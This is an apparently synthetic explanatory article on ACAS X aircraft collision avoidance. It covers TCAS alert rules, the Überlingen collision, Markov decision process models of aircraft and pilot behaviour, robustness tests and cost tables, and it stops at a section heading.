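# ACAS X: optimizing aircraft collision avoidance alerts with probabilistic models and cost tables

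## How TCAS decides to alert, and why its rules became hard to change

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that warn pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tell them how to avoid it. The version for airliners is meant to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger and cargo aircraft have carried since the 1990s. Both systems choose from the same set of instructions to pilots. Engineers wrote the TCAS rules for choosing an instruction by hand over several decades. For ACAS X, they wrote a probabilistic model of flight and a list of costs, and a computer used these to work out the best instruction for each situation and stored the results as a table of numbers.

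*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) traces the demand for such equipment to collisions over the United States. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. The outcry led to the founding of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, two years later. A collision over San Diego killed 144 people in 1978, and another over Cerritos, California, killed 82 in 1986. Congress then made TCAS compulsory on larger airliners, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) later extended the requirement worldwide.

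### The last minute before a collision

Collision avoidance is the last of several layers of protection. Airspace design and flight planning keep most aircraft apart, for example by giving eastbound and westbound flights different altitudes. Air traffic controllers, or pilots looking out of the window, resolve most of the remaining conflicts. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a collision avoidance system works mainly in the final minute before a possible impact, when those layers have failed or appear to have failed. TCAS therefore works independently of ground systems. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, measures how long each reply takes, and reads the other aircraft's altitude from the reply.

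The aircraft carrying TCAS is called the own aircraft, and the one it must avoid is the intruder. TCAS gives the crew two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory (TA), spoken as "Traffic, traffic", prompts them to look for the intruder and prepare, but not to manoeuvre. A resolution advisory (RA) is an instruction about vertical speed, such as "Climb, climb" or "Level off, level off", and never an instruction to turn. Some RAs require a change in the flight path, while others only forbid one, as when a level aircraft must not descend.

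Collisions are too rare to measure a system by, so engineers count near misses in simulation. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The standard measure of safety follows from it:

risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with the system ÷ probability of an NMAC without it

A risk ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio of 0.1 means it removes nine-tenths of the risk. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 when both carry it and both crews comply. These correspond to risk ratios of roughly 0.13 and 0.016.

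The ratio is a net figure because TCAS will also cause some NMACs that would not have happened without it, according to the FAA's booklet on TCAS version 7.1. Analysts count these "induced" cases separately from those TCAS fails to prevent.

### From projection to advisory

TCAS starts by extending the present paths of both aircraft in straight lines. It mainly computes tau, an estimate of the time until the aircraft are closest to each other. Range tau is the distance between them divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. Two airliners closing head-on at a combined 900 knots cover a quarter of a nautical mile each second, so they are 8.75 nautical miles apart when range tau is 35 seconds. Vertical tau is the same calculation for altitude, and gives the time until both aircraft are at the same altitude.

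Broadly, an RA requires both times to be below a threshold. Time alone is a poor guide when the aircraft are closing slowly, because one can drift very near another while tau stays large. TCAS therefore also uses a fixed distance and a fixed altitude difference, inside which an intruder counts as a threat even at low closing speeds. All the limits depend on the own aircraft's altitude:

| Own altitude (feet) | TA threshold (seconds) | RA threshold (seconds) | Fixed range for RA (nautical miles) | Fixed altitude difference for RA (feet) | Vertical separation sought (feet) |
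|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 0.20 | 600 | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 | 20 | 0.35 | 600 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 | 25 | 0.55 | 600 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 | 30 | 0.80 | 600 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 700 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 800 | 700 |

Once an intruder meets the RA criteria, TCAS projects a standard climb and a standard descent for its own aircraft and compares the vertical separation that each would give at the closest point. It normally chooses the direction that gives more separation. However, it prefers a manoeuvre that avoids crossing the intruder's altitude if that manoeuvre gives at least the separation in the last column of the table, even if crossing would give more.

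TCAS then chooses the advisory's strength by projecting the available advisories in the chosen direction and selecting the least disruptive one that achieves the required separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the direction is down and the required separation is 400 feet. The options are to limit the climb to 500 feet per minute, stop climbing, descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or descend at 2,500 feet per minute. The two mildest would provide too little separation, so the pilot hears an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

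All these projections assume that the pilot does nothing for 5 seconds after the RA, then accelerates vertically at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, until the aircraft reaches the advised rate. At that acceleration, a level aircraft needs about three seconds to reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). With 35 seconds' notice, it gains about 710 feet, which is enough to meet the 600-foot requirement at cruising altitude against a level intruder at the same height. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to react instead of 5, the aircraft gains about 585 feet, which is not enough.

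TCAS repeats its calculations every second and can revise its advice. It can strengthen a climb or descent to 2,500 feet per minute, reverse the direction, or weaken the advice once the aircraft are far enough apart vertically. For a reversal or strengthening, its calculations assume a quicker pilot response, within 2.5 seconds and at 0.35 g. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends. If both units select the same direction at the same moment, the unit on the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its advice.

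The basic steps fit on a page, but the working logic is far longer because those steps handled some cases badly in practice. Engineers blocked all RAs within about 1,000 feet of the ground. They added a filter to suppress RAs when the aircraft will pass well apart horizontally. They also changed the RAs for cases where one TCAS aircraft is climbing and another is descending toward it, with plenty of altitude still between them. Pilots had been disobeying most RAs to reverse their vertical motion in this situation, so TCAS now begins with an RA to limit vertical speed. The FAA's booklet refers to "numerous special conditions" throughout the logic.

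### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots and a Tupolev 154M with 69 people on board were flying level at about 36,000 feet, on crossing courses near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling both, while also guiding a delayed Airbus towards another airport from a second workstation. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs what followed from the flight recorders:

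- **21:34:42.** Both crews receive a TA.
- **21:34:49.** The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet.
- **21:34:56.** TCAS issues matching RAs. The Boeing is to descend and the Tupolev to climb, but the Tupolev's pilot is already pushing the control column forward.
- **21:34:59.** The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS is calling for a climb. The pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down. Four seconds later the controller repeats the instruction.
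- **21:35:10.** TCAS tells the Boeing crew, who have been complying, to descend faster.
- **21:35:24.** TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster.
- **21:35:32.** The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. All 71 people die.

For more than half a minute both aircraft descended together, and the Boeing's advisory remained "descend". The version of TCAS on board, version 7, could reverse an advisory only if four conditions were met. The new direction had to be predicted to give more separation than the old one, and more than 100 feet. The aircraft receiving the advisory already had to be more than 100 feet above the other for a reversal to a climb, or more than 100 feet below it for a reversal to a descent. At least 9 seconds had to have passed since the first RA, and at least 4 had to remain. The designers set these limits to keep reversals rare, since pilots would stop trusting a system that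 often reversed its advisories. The BFU found that the conditions for a reversal were not met. The FAA's booklet uses the term "vertical chase" for two aircraft close in altitude and moving in the same vertical direction, with one pilot obeying the RA and the other not.

The BFU found that the immediate causes of the collision were the controller's late recognition of the conflict and the Tupolev crew's descent against the RA. The underlying causes it identified were inadequate staffing at Zurich and international rules that left unclear whether an RA took priority over a controller. The collision was not mainly a software failure. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, indicated that the first pair of RAs would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them.

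Still, a last-resort safety system has to cope with people who do something unexpected, and here the logic did not. Eurocontrol also simulated the encounter with CP 112, a proposed change to TCAS that engineers had developed before the accident. The modified logic reversed the Boeing's advisory, and the aircraft missed each other provided that the Boeing crew complied. Kochenderfer and colleagues accept that a later modification dealt with this situation, but argue that the weakness is more general. TCAS bases its advisories on a single predicted future in which the pilot responds as assumed, and recorded radar data show that pilots often respond differently. If they are right, a patch for one encounter geometry leaves undiscovered problems in others.

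### Alerts during normal flying

The opposite fault, alerting when nothing is wrong, is much more common. In 2008 the FAA began a programme to monitor TCAS in service, using ground receivers that pick up the report an aircraft transmits when its TCAS issues an RA. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes a collection of more than 100,000 encounters from 21 busy areas around American airports. More than 80% of the alerts came from normal operations.

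Visual separation of 500 feet accounted for 51% of them, airport traffic patterns for 15%, approaches to parallel runways for 12%, controlled separation of 1,000 feet for 6%, and everything else for 16%. An FAA (2012) briefing instead attributes 65% to 500-foot separation and 7% to aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart.

The thresholds explain most of this. In American airspace, an aircraft under a controller's direction may legally pass 500 feet above or below a light aircraft whose pilot is flying by sight. Below 20,000 feet, the fixed altitude threshold for an RA is 600 feet. Two aircraft legally separated by 500 feet therefore already meet the vertical condition, and can trigger an RA once the range between them shrinks enough.

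TCAS can alert unnecessarily when an aircraft is about to level off, because it projects the aircraft's current path in a straight line. For example, if an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and is 1,500 feet below another in level flight, vertical tau is 30 seconds. The climbing pilot may plan to level off 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, but TCAS has no information about that plan and projects the climb through the other aircraft's altitude. It delays the level aircraft's RA for up to five seconds in case the climb is ending, which helps in some cases. Unnecessary alerts can also occur on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where the paths can be closer together than the fixed range in the table.

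Some of these alerts are useful, since an aircraft on a parallel approach can stray and a climbing pilot can miss the assigned altitude. The American figures do not carry over directly to other regions, where 500-foot visual separation is rare, although Holland and colleagues report that alerts during level-offs are frequent in Europe as well. Unnecessary alerts pull aircraft away from the altitudes that controllers expect and accustom pilots to disregarding RAs. According to the FAA's booklet, in most cases where a crew did not respond at all, the pilots could see the other aircraft or were flying visual approaches to parallel runways. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, note that aviation organisations in the United States and abroad had asked for fewer RAs. Plans to fly aircraft closer together risked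 producing more of them.

### Nearly six years for version 7.1

The obvious remedy was to adjust the existing rules, but this could be slow, as with version 7.1. That version's main changes were to the reversal logic and a spoken instruction. The reversal logic was improved to handle the vertical chase better, in response to Überlingen and a near collision in Japan in 2001. The instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", used in version 7.0, was replaced with "Level off, level off" because some pilots who needed to reduce their rate of climb or descent had increased it instead, towards the intruder.

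Developing and validating this small set of changes took nearly six years, according to Holland and colleagues. The new standard was approved in June 2008, about six years after the Überlingen collision in July 2002, and equipment was expected in service two or three years later.

Much of that effort went into checking that fixing one problem had not caused another. Eurocontrol and RTCA, the American body that writes avionics standards, first studied the two changes separately. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped to develop TCAS from the 1970s, then tested version 7.1 as a whole on 500,000 simulated encounters. A laboratory evaluation of the new logic covered encounters in which both crews obeyed, one crew did not, or only one aircraft had TCAS. It was needed to check whether improving reversals for pilots who disobeyed had made them worse for pilots who obeyed. Even a minor change to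 the green arc that marks the advised vertical speed on the pilot's display required separate confirmation that it did not affect performance.

The new wording also makes pilots do more than some encounters require. A pilot who once would have had to slow a climb to 1,000 feet per minute must now stop climbing. The FAA accepted a modest increase in deviations from assigned altitudes in exchange for an unambiguous instruction, and warned that controllers would see more unexpected level-offs.

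Katz and colleagues trace the difficulty to the form of the logic. Many if-then rules act on the same projections, so changing one rule or parameter can shift both the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to foresee. The six-year figure warrants some caution because it comes from the laboratory that was developing the replacement, and because part of any such period goes to international agreement and testing, which a table of numbers would also need. More importantly, the people maintaining TCAS had no direct way to specify fewer alerts at the same level of safety. They could only change a rule and simulate the effect.

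### Deriving the logic instead of writing it

In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a different approach. Engineers would build a probabilistic model, known as a Markov decision process, of how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave. They would assign a very high cost to an NMAC and small costs to alerting a crew, strengthening an advisory or reversing it. A computer would then find the advisory with the lowest expected cost in every situation the model covers. To change the system's behaviour, developers would change the model or the costs and run the computation again, instead of writing each decision rule by hand. They would still have to check whether the result was safe and whether pilots would accept it.

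Because the method separates the logic from any one kind of aircraft or sensor, it has produced several variants:

- **ACAS Xa** is the successor to TCAS for large crewed aircraft, and combines transponder interrogation with the satellite-derived positions that other aircraft broadcast.
- **ACAS Xo** applies special logic to one aircraft that the crew selects, for example the neighbour on a parallel approach, and leaves Xa protection in place against all others.
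- **ACAS Xu** is for unmanned aircraft, and can advise turns as well as climbs and descents.
- **ACAS sXu** is the version for small unmanned aircraft.
- **ACAS Xr** is for rotorcraft, and like Xu and sXu it can advise turns and asks for gentler climbs and descents than Xa.

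## Modelling how aircraft and pilots behave

All of these variants rest on a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical description of a problem in which someone must act repeatedly without knowing for certain what each action will lead to. An MDP has four parts:

- **S**: the set of possible states.
- **A**: the set of available actions.
- **T(s, a, s′)**: the probability that the next state will be s′ if the present state is s and the system takes action a.
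- **C(s, a)**: the immediate cost of taking action a in state s.

A policy assigns one action to every state. The optimal policy has the lowest expected total cost, which is the sum of the immediate costs over the steps ahead, averaged over all the ways the encounter could unfold. In collision avoidance, each step lasts one second, and the actions are the advisories, including "no advisory".

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that affects the future, such as an advisory that the pilot heard three seconds ago and has not yet acted on.

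### The vertical model

MIT Lincoln Laboratory built up the model in stages. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, began with a head-on encounter in which the system could issue one advisory and never change it. A year later Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, added reversals and strengthenings. Their state has five variables, each restricted to a grid of values:

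| Variable | Meaning | Grid | Number of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | −1,000 to 1,000 feet, every 100 | 21 |
| ḣ₀ | Own vertical rate | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, every 250 | 21 |
| ḣ₁ | Intruder's vertical rate | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, every 250 | 21 |
| τ | Time to horizontal conflict | 0 to 40 seconds, every second | 41 |
| s_RA | Current advisory and time until the pilot responds | – | 23 |

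Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives about 8.7 million states. The variable s_RA has 23 values: one for no advisory, five countdown values for each of two first advisories, and three for each of four later ones. Katz and colleagues describe the same variables in the version of ACAS X's vertical logic that regulators accepted: the relative altitude, the two vertical rates, the previous advisory and τ.

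The advisories in the 2011 model are a reduced set. The table gives the downward ones, and the upward ones mirror them.

| Advisory | Vertical rate | Pilot's assumed acceleration | What it can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | – | Anything |
| Descend, as a first advisory | At least 1,500 feet per minute down | 1/4 g after 5 seconds | No advisory |
| Descend, as a later advisory | At least 1,500 feet per minute down | 1/3 g after 3 seconds | Any climb advisory (a reversal), or "increase descent" (a weakening) |
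| Increase descent | At least 2,500 feet per minute down | 1/3 g after 3 seconds | Either descend advisory |

The two "descend" advisories look the same to the pilot. The model separates them because crews are assumed to respond faster and more firmly when already dealing with an advisory. The set leaves out advisories that only forbid a manoeuvre, such as "do not climb", because TCAS developers were then debating their usefulness. Adding them is easy, since computation and storage grow only in proportion to the number of actions. The full ACAS X specification has 16 advisories besides "clear of conflict", according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021).

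The uncertainty in this model comes from random accelerations. In each second, both aircraft accelerate up or down by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. The exception is an own aircraft whose pilot is carrying out an advisory, which accelerates at exactly the rate in the table until it reaches the advised vertical rate. If a₀ and a₁ are the accelerations of the own aircraft and the intruder, and all quantities are in feet and seconds, the state one second later is:

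h′ = h + (ḣ₁ − ḣ₀) + ½(a₁ − a₀)

ḣ₀′ = ḣ₀ + a₀

ḣ₁′ = ḣ₁ + a₁

τ′ = τ − 1

A typical acceleration changes the vertical rate by only 180 feet per minute, but the effects add up. For an aircraft that starts level, the standard deviation of its altitude around a straight-line projection is about 155 feet after 20 seconds and about 440 feet after 40. Since an NMAC means a vertical gap of less than 100 feet, a straight-line projection 20 seconds ahead cannot reliably distinguish a collision from a miss of 200 feet.

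Aircraft in the model drift at random, whereas a pilot who levels off at an assigned altitude makes one deliberate change and then holds the new path. In their 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed testing whether a more realistic model of motion would improve the policy, and keeping the simple one if the gain was small. According to Katz and colleagues, ACAS X still uses normally distributed accelerations for the intruder.

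### Separating horizontal from vertical motion

Real encounters are rarely head-on, and aircraft turn. The 2010 report estimated that a full three-dimensional model would need 11 variables, including both ground speeds and both turn rates. With 21 grid values for each variable, the model would have 3.5 × 10¹⁴ states, far too many to compute or store.

The solution depends on the fact that the advisories change only vertical motion. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, split the state into a controlled part, s_c, which holds the altitude, the vertical rates and the advisory, and an uncontrolled part, s_u, which holds the horizontal geometry. They make three assumptions:

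- Horizontal motion depends only on the present horizontal state, so advisories have no effect on it.
- Until the encounter ends, the cost in each second depends only on the vertical state and the advisory.
- The encounter ends when the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally, and the final cost depends on their vertical separation at that moment.

Under these assumptions, the vertical problem depends on the horizontal one only through τ, the time remaining until horizontal conflict. If τ were known, a computer could solve the vertical problem separately. The computer therefore solves it once for each value of τ from 0 to 39 seconds, and once more for conflicts beyond that horizon. The resulting tables, J_k(s_c, a), give the expected cost of advisory a when horizontal conflict is k seconds away.

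A separate calculation gives the probability of each value of τ. Three variables describe the horizontal geometry: the range, the relative speed, and the angle between the relative velocity and the bearing of the intruder. Both aircraft again accelerate at random, this time horizontally. Let D_k(s_u) be the probability that horizontal conflict begins in exactly k seconds. D₀ is 1 if the aircraft are already within 500 feet and 0 otherwise. For states outside that distance, each later value follows from the one before:

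D_k(s_u) = Σ T(s_u, s_u′) D_{k−1}(s_u′), summed over all next states s_u′

In other words, the chance of a conflict in 10 seconds is the chance of a conflict in 9 seconds, averaged over where the aircraft may be one second from now. Whatever probability remains after 39 seconds goes to "beyond the horizon". In flight, the system combines the two sets of tables:

J(s, a) = D_beyond(s_u) J_beyond(s_c, a) + Σ D_k(s_u) J_k(s_c, a), summed over k = 0 to 39

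The system then selects the advisory with the lowest J. The horizontal grid has 99 ranges, 101 speeds and 73 angles, which makes about 730,000 states. The vertical grid, with the 23 advisory states above, has about 213,000 states for each value of τ. Storing the tables separately takes about 500 megabytes, while a single table covering every combination would take more than a terabyte.

In one simulated encounter from the paper, ACAS X calculated 17 seconds in that there was a 40% probability of no horizontal conflict within the next 40 seconds. If a conflict did occur, it would come after 12 seconds on average. Dividing range by closing speed, much as TCAS does, gave 21.65 seconds. "Descend" had a slightly lower expected cost than waiting, so ACAS X issued it. The intruder then began to descend faster, ACAS X reversed to a climb three seconds later, and the aircraft passed 595 feet apart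 vertically. With TCAS, the alert came 13 seconds earlier and was also reversed, and the aircraft passed 44 feet apart. The developers chose this example, but it shows how the model responds when the most likely outcome doesn't happen.

They also compared ways of estimating τ over one million nearly head-on encounters:

| Logic | Conflicts | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized, with a computed distribution over τ | 2 | 540,113 |
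| Optimized, with a distribution from 100 random samples | 11 | 400,457 |
| Optimized, with a single estimate of τ | 1 | 939,745 |
| TCAS version 7.1 | 101 | 994,640 |

Using the full distribution instead of a single estimate removed over 40% of the optimized logic's alerts but did not make it safer. There were fewer alerts because the full distribution can show that two converging aircraft will probably pass well apart. The comparison with TCAS favours the new system because the encounters came from the same type of random motion that the developers had used to optimize the logic.

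Splitting the problem makes the combined policy only "approximately optimal", as the developers call it. Each table J_k gives the cost of acting optimally when τ is known, so the weighted average assumes the system will know τ exactly from the next second onwards, when in fact τ will still be uncertain. The third assumption also fails when two aircraft fly nearly parallel and stay within 500 feet of each other for many seconds. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos addressed this by running the vertical model for five more steps after τ reaches zero, so that an advisory issued at that point can still prevent a collision.

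### Pilots who respond late

The first versions of the model used the fixed 5-second pilot response delay assumed in TCAS. As a result, the system issues no first advisory with 5 seconds or less to go, because the modelled pilot could not act in time and the alert would only add cost, even though a real pilot might react in two seconds. In radar data from the Boston area cited in the 2010 report, only 13% of responses were as prompt and strong as assumed in TCAS, and 24% were in the wrong direction.

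Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, a paper for the 2011 American Control Conference, replaced the fixed delay with a chance of responding in each second. For a first advisory the chance is 1/6, so the probability of a delay of exactly n seconds is

(5/6)ⁿ × 1/6

In the model, a pilot's delay in responding to the first advisory follows a geometric distribution with a mean of 5 seconds. About half of the pilots respond within 3 seconds, but about 13% take more than 10. For later advisories, the pilot has a 1/4 chance of responding in each second, which gives a mean delay of 3 seconds.

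The geometric model is more realistic than a fixed delay, and it needs no countdown because the chance of a response in the next second is always the same. The state only has to record whether the pilot is responding. However, the constant chance also means that a pilot who has ignored an advisory for 20 seconds is as likely to act in the next second as one who has just heard it. Every pilot in the model eventually complies if the advisory stays in place.

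The paper offers two versions, which differ in what a pilot does when an advisory changes:

- In the **linear model**, the pilot either follows the current advisory or follows none. When the advisory changes, the pilot takes up the new one with probability 1/4 and otherwise stops following advisories altogether. When it ends, the pilot returns to normal flight at once. Six advisories with two responses each, plus the state with no advisory, make 13 response states.
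- In the **quadratic model**, the pilot may still be following an old advisory. When the advisory changes from "descend" to "climb", a pilot who was descending continues to descend with probability 3/4 in each second. The same applies when the advisory ends. Seven possible advisories on display and seven possible responses make 49 response states.

The paper gives the vertical problem about 472,000 discrete states in the linear model and 1.75 million in the quadratic one. These appear to be counts of state–advisory pairs. The linear model's grid of altitudes and vertical rates has 9,261 points, which with 13 response states makes about 120,000 states. Three choices are available when there is no advisory and four in each of the other 12 response states, 51 in all, and 51 × 9,261 is 472,311. The same calculation gives 1.75 million for the quadratic model and reproduces the paper's table sizes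 of 151 and 560 megabytes.

The choice of model changes the advice. For example, when both aircraft are level and the pilot is following a "descend" advisory, the policy reverses to a climb in a wider range of situations with the quadratic model, because the pilot will probably keep descending for a few seconds after the reversal and needs more time. With the linear model, a reversal at least stops most pilots from descending, which is much safer than continuing towards the intruder.

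The two policies differ even more in when they strengthen an advisory. The quadratic policy sometimes tells the pilot to descend faster, but the same slice of the linear policy never does. In the linear model, asking for a faster descent makes three pilots in four abandon the descent they are already flying, so it is better to leave the advisory unchanged. No pilot data support that behaviour. It is a side effect of keeping the number of states small, but the policy is optimized as if pilots really behaved that way.

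To measure how much the pilot model matters, the authors optimized the logic separately for linear, quadratic and fixed-delay pilots. They then tested each result, and TCAS, with all three types of simulated pilot. Each test used 500,000 encounters from a statistical model fitted to nine months of radar data. The table shows NMACs per 100,000 encounters:

| Simulated pilot | Logic for linear pilots | Logic for quadratic pilots | Logic for fixed-delay pilots | TCAS |
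|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.2 | 7.9 | 14.0 | 26.9 |
| Quadratic | 6.5 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 20.6 |
| Fixed delay | 5.9 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 11.3 |

The logic for fixed-delay pilots performs well when pilots respond on schedule, but its NMAC rate rises by 142% when they follow the linear model. The rate for TCAS rises by almost as much, 138%, which suggests that the weakness comes from assuming a fixed pilot response and would persist in any table built on that assumption. The two logics optimized for variable pilots stay within a narrow range across all three rows. The standard errors average about 10% of the estimates, so a doubling is meaningful but a difference as small as 5.8 against 5.9 is not.

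This robustness required few extra alerts. The logics for variable pilots alerted in about 13% of encounters and the logic for fixed-delay pilots in 11.5%, compared with 47.5% for TCAS. All three optimized logics strengthened their advisories more often than TCAS, in roughly 4% to 6% of encounters compared with a little over 1%. According to the paper's text, the quadratic logic strengthens more often than the linear one, but the paper's results show the reverse in every test.

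Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos acknowledge that neither model includes a pilot who flies against the advisory, does something else entirely, or responds with more or less force than expected. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, criticise the response models commonly used in simulation because they ignore the encounter's geometry and how the system has been alerting. If pilots are least likely to comply in certain encounters, an average response rate can understate the risk in them. The geometric model has the same limitation, and Katz and colleagues report that ACAS X uses a geometric distribution for pilot delay.

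### When the model is wrong

A policy is optimal only for the model used to compute it. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and Radecki, who were developing the system, warn in *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) that inaccuracies in the model could create vulnerabilities once the system is in use. The 2011 Lincoln Laboratory report by Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos contains the fullest early tests of how serious this problem is.

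The developers took the logic from the simple head-on model and ran it in three-dimensional encounters, estimating τ by dividing range by closing speed. They first tested how the logic coped with more or less erratic flight. They had optimized it for vertical accelerations with a standard deviation of 8 feet per second squared, so they varied the simulated aircraft's standard deviation from 0 to 15 and ran one million simulations at each setting. The alert rate was lowest when the simulated value matched the modelled one. NMACs became more frequent as flight became more erratic, but the optimized logic had far fewer than TCAS at every setting.

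The developers then held the true figure at 8 and optimized the logic for values from 0 to 15. Logic optimized for more erratic flight produced more alerts and fewer NMACs. Overestimating how erratically aircraft fly therefore makes the system more cautious, but it also bothers pilots more often.

A harder test replaced the random accelerations with the encounter model fitted to radar data, in which turns and changes of vertical rate follow recorded patterns. The developers also tried a variant called robust dynamic programming. It uses three versions of the motion model, with standard deviations of 4, 6 and 8, and at each step assumes whichever gives the highest expected cost. The results, with the cost of an alert expressed as a fraction of the cost of an NMAC, were:

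| Logic | Alert cost | NMACs per 1,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | – | 11.3 | 92.9% |
| Optimized | 0.01 | 0.88 | 93.2% |
| Robust | 0.01 | 0.30 | 96.3% |
| Robust | 0.10 | 2.90 | 83.1% |

The ordinary optimized logic had about one-thirteenth as many NMACs as TCAS at nearly the same alert rate, even though its motion model was wrong in both structure and settings. The robust version reduced NMACs further but issued a few more alerts. With the higher alert cost, the robust version had fewer NMACs and fewer alerts than TCAS. The report describes this last reduction in NMACs as potentially an order of magnitude, but its figures give a factor of about four.

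The factor of 13 probably overstates the optimized logic's advantage over TCAS. It comes from the setting of the motion model that produced the fewest NMACs, which the developers could identify only after running the tests. The encounters were also unusually dangerous, since TCAS alerted in 93% of them. In the pilot-response experiments, which drew on the same radar-based model, TCAS alerted about half as often. There, the logics for variable pilots had between a quarter and two-thirds as many NMACs as TCAS. The evidence that the optimized logic tolerates model errors is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular margin over TCAS.

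An overall rate can also hide a small group of situations where the logic fails badly. The developers looked for these by computing the probability of an NMAC from each of the 8.7 million states, which took eight seconds. They repeated this with true standard deviations of 0, 8 and 15. As flight became more erratic, the dangerous region spread and its edges blurred, but the published plots showed no isolated pockets of high risk. Those plots cover only selected slices of the state space. The calculation also assumes random accelerations, so it cannot reveal states that are dangerous because real pilots fly differently.

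The robustness tests varied little except the motion of the aircraft. The own aircraft's pilot always responded on schedule, the sensors were perfect, and there was a single intruder without a collision avoidance system. Later chapters of the report relax these conditions, mostly one or two at a time. The model also assumes that the intruder's random accelerations are independent of what the own aircraft does, so it does not cover an intruder whose crew sees the own aircraft and manoeuvres to avoid it, perhaps in the same direction. Blom, Hernandez Medel and colleagues, from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, the company everis and Eurocontrol, later complained that existing methods for validating collision avoidance systems accounted for sensor noise and variation in pilot behaviour only to a limited extent.

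Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also planned to test the logic on recorded radar tracks. They expected the tracks to help tune the model and the costs, but the recordings contain few NMACs, partly because TCAS prevents them.

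## Setting the costs and finding the alert threshold they imply

The models of aircraft and pilots give the probability of each outcome. To choose between advisories, the computer also needs a measure of how bad each outcome is, which the developers supply as the cost function C(s, a). Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer published a full set of costs with their pilot-response experiments. The 2011 Lincoln Laboratory report by Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos has almost the same set for its head-on model:

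| Event | Conference paper | Lincoln Laboratory report | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 | 1 | Prevent collisions |
| First alert | 0.01 | 0.01 | Limit false alerts and deviations from course |
| Strengthening | 0.009 | 0.009 | Limit demands for steeper climbs and descents |
| Reversal | 0.01 | 0.01 | Limit changes of direction |
| Each second without an alert | −0.000001 | −0.0001 | End an advisory once the danger has passed |

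These are research values, not the costs in the certified system. Only the ratios between them matter, since doubling every cost would not change which advisory has the lowest cost. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos write that they chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily", but they gave an alert a low cost compared with an NMAC. They also gave a strengthening a lower cost than a reversal because a strengthening requires a less severe manoeuvre.

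### What each cost does

The costs add up over an encounter. An alert followed by a reversal and a strengthening costs 0.029, less than 3% of the cost of an NMAC. If an NMAC happens despite an alert, the total is 1.01, compared with 1 without one, so the logic does not issue alerts that would come too late to help.

The negative cost in the last row is a small reward for time spent without an advisory. Without it, continuing an advisory would add no cost, so the costs would give the logic no basis for ending one. The two sources give values for this reward that differ by a factor of 100. With the larger value, a 30-second advisory forgoes 0.003, almost a third of the cost of the alert itself, which is enough to favor short advisories. With the smaller value, it forgoes only 0.00003, which does little more than break ties. For its three-dimensional experiments, the Lincoln Laboratory report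 reduced the alert cost to 0.001 and left the other costs unchanged, so ten seconds under an advisory added as much cost as issuing it.

How cautious the logic is also depends on which events incur the NMAC cost. In the conference paper, the model applies the full cost if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically when they come within 1,000 feet horizontally, twice the standard horizontal distance. The logic therefore treats some misses as NMACs, which makes it more cautious without changing the costs in the table.

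The alert cost covers several harms that the model leaves out. Too many alerts can disrupt traffic, make pilots less likely to comply, and cause collisions with other aircraft nearby, according to the Lincoln Laboratory report. The model has only one intruder, and its pilot's chance of responding does not depend on past false alerts. Other warning systems show that the loss of trust is a real risk. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) describes equipment, such as air cargo screeners, that can perform well in tests and still raise so many false alarms that operators ignore it or switch it off.

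### The threshold for a single decision

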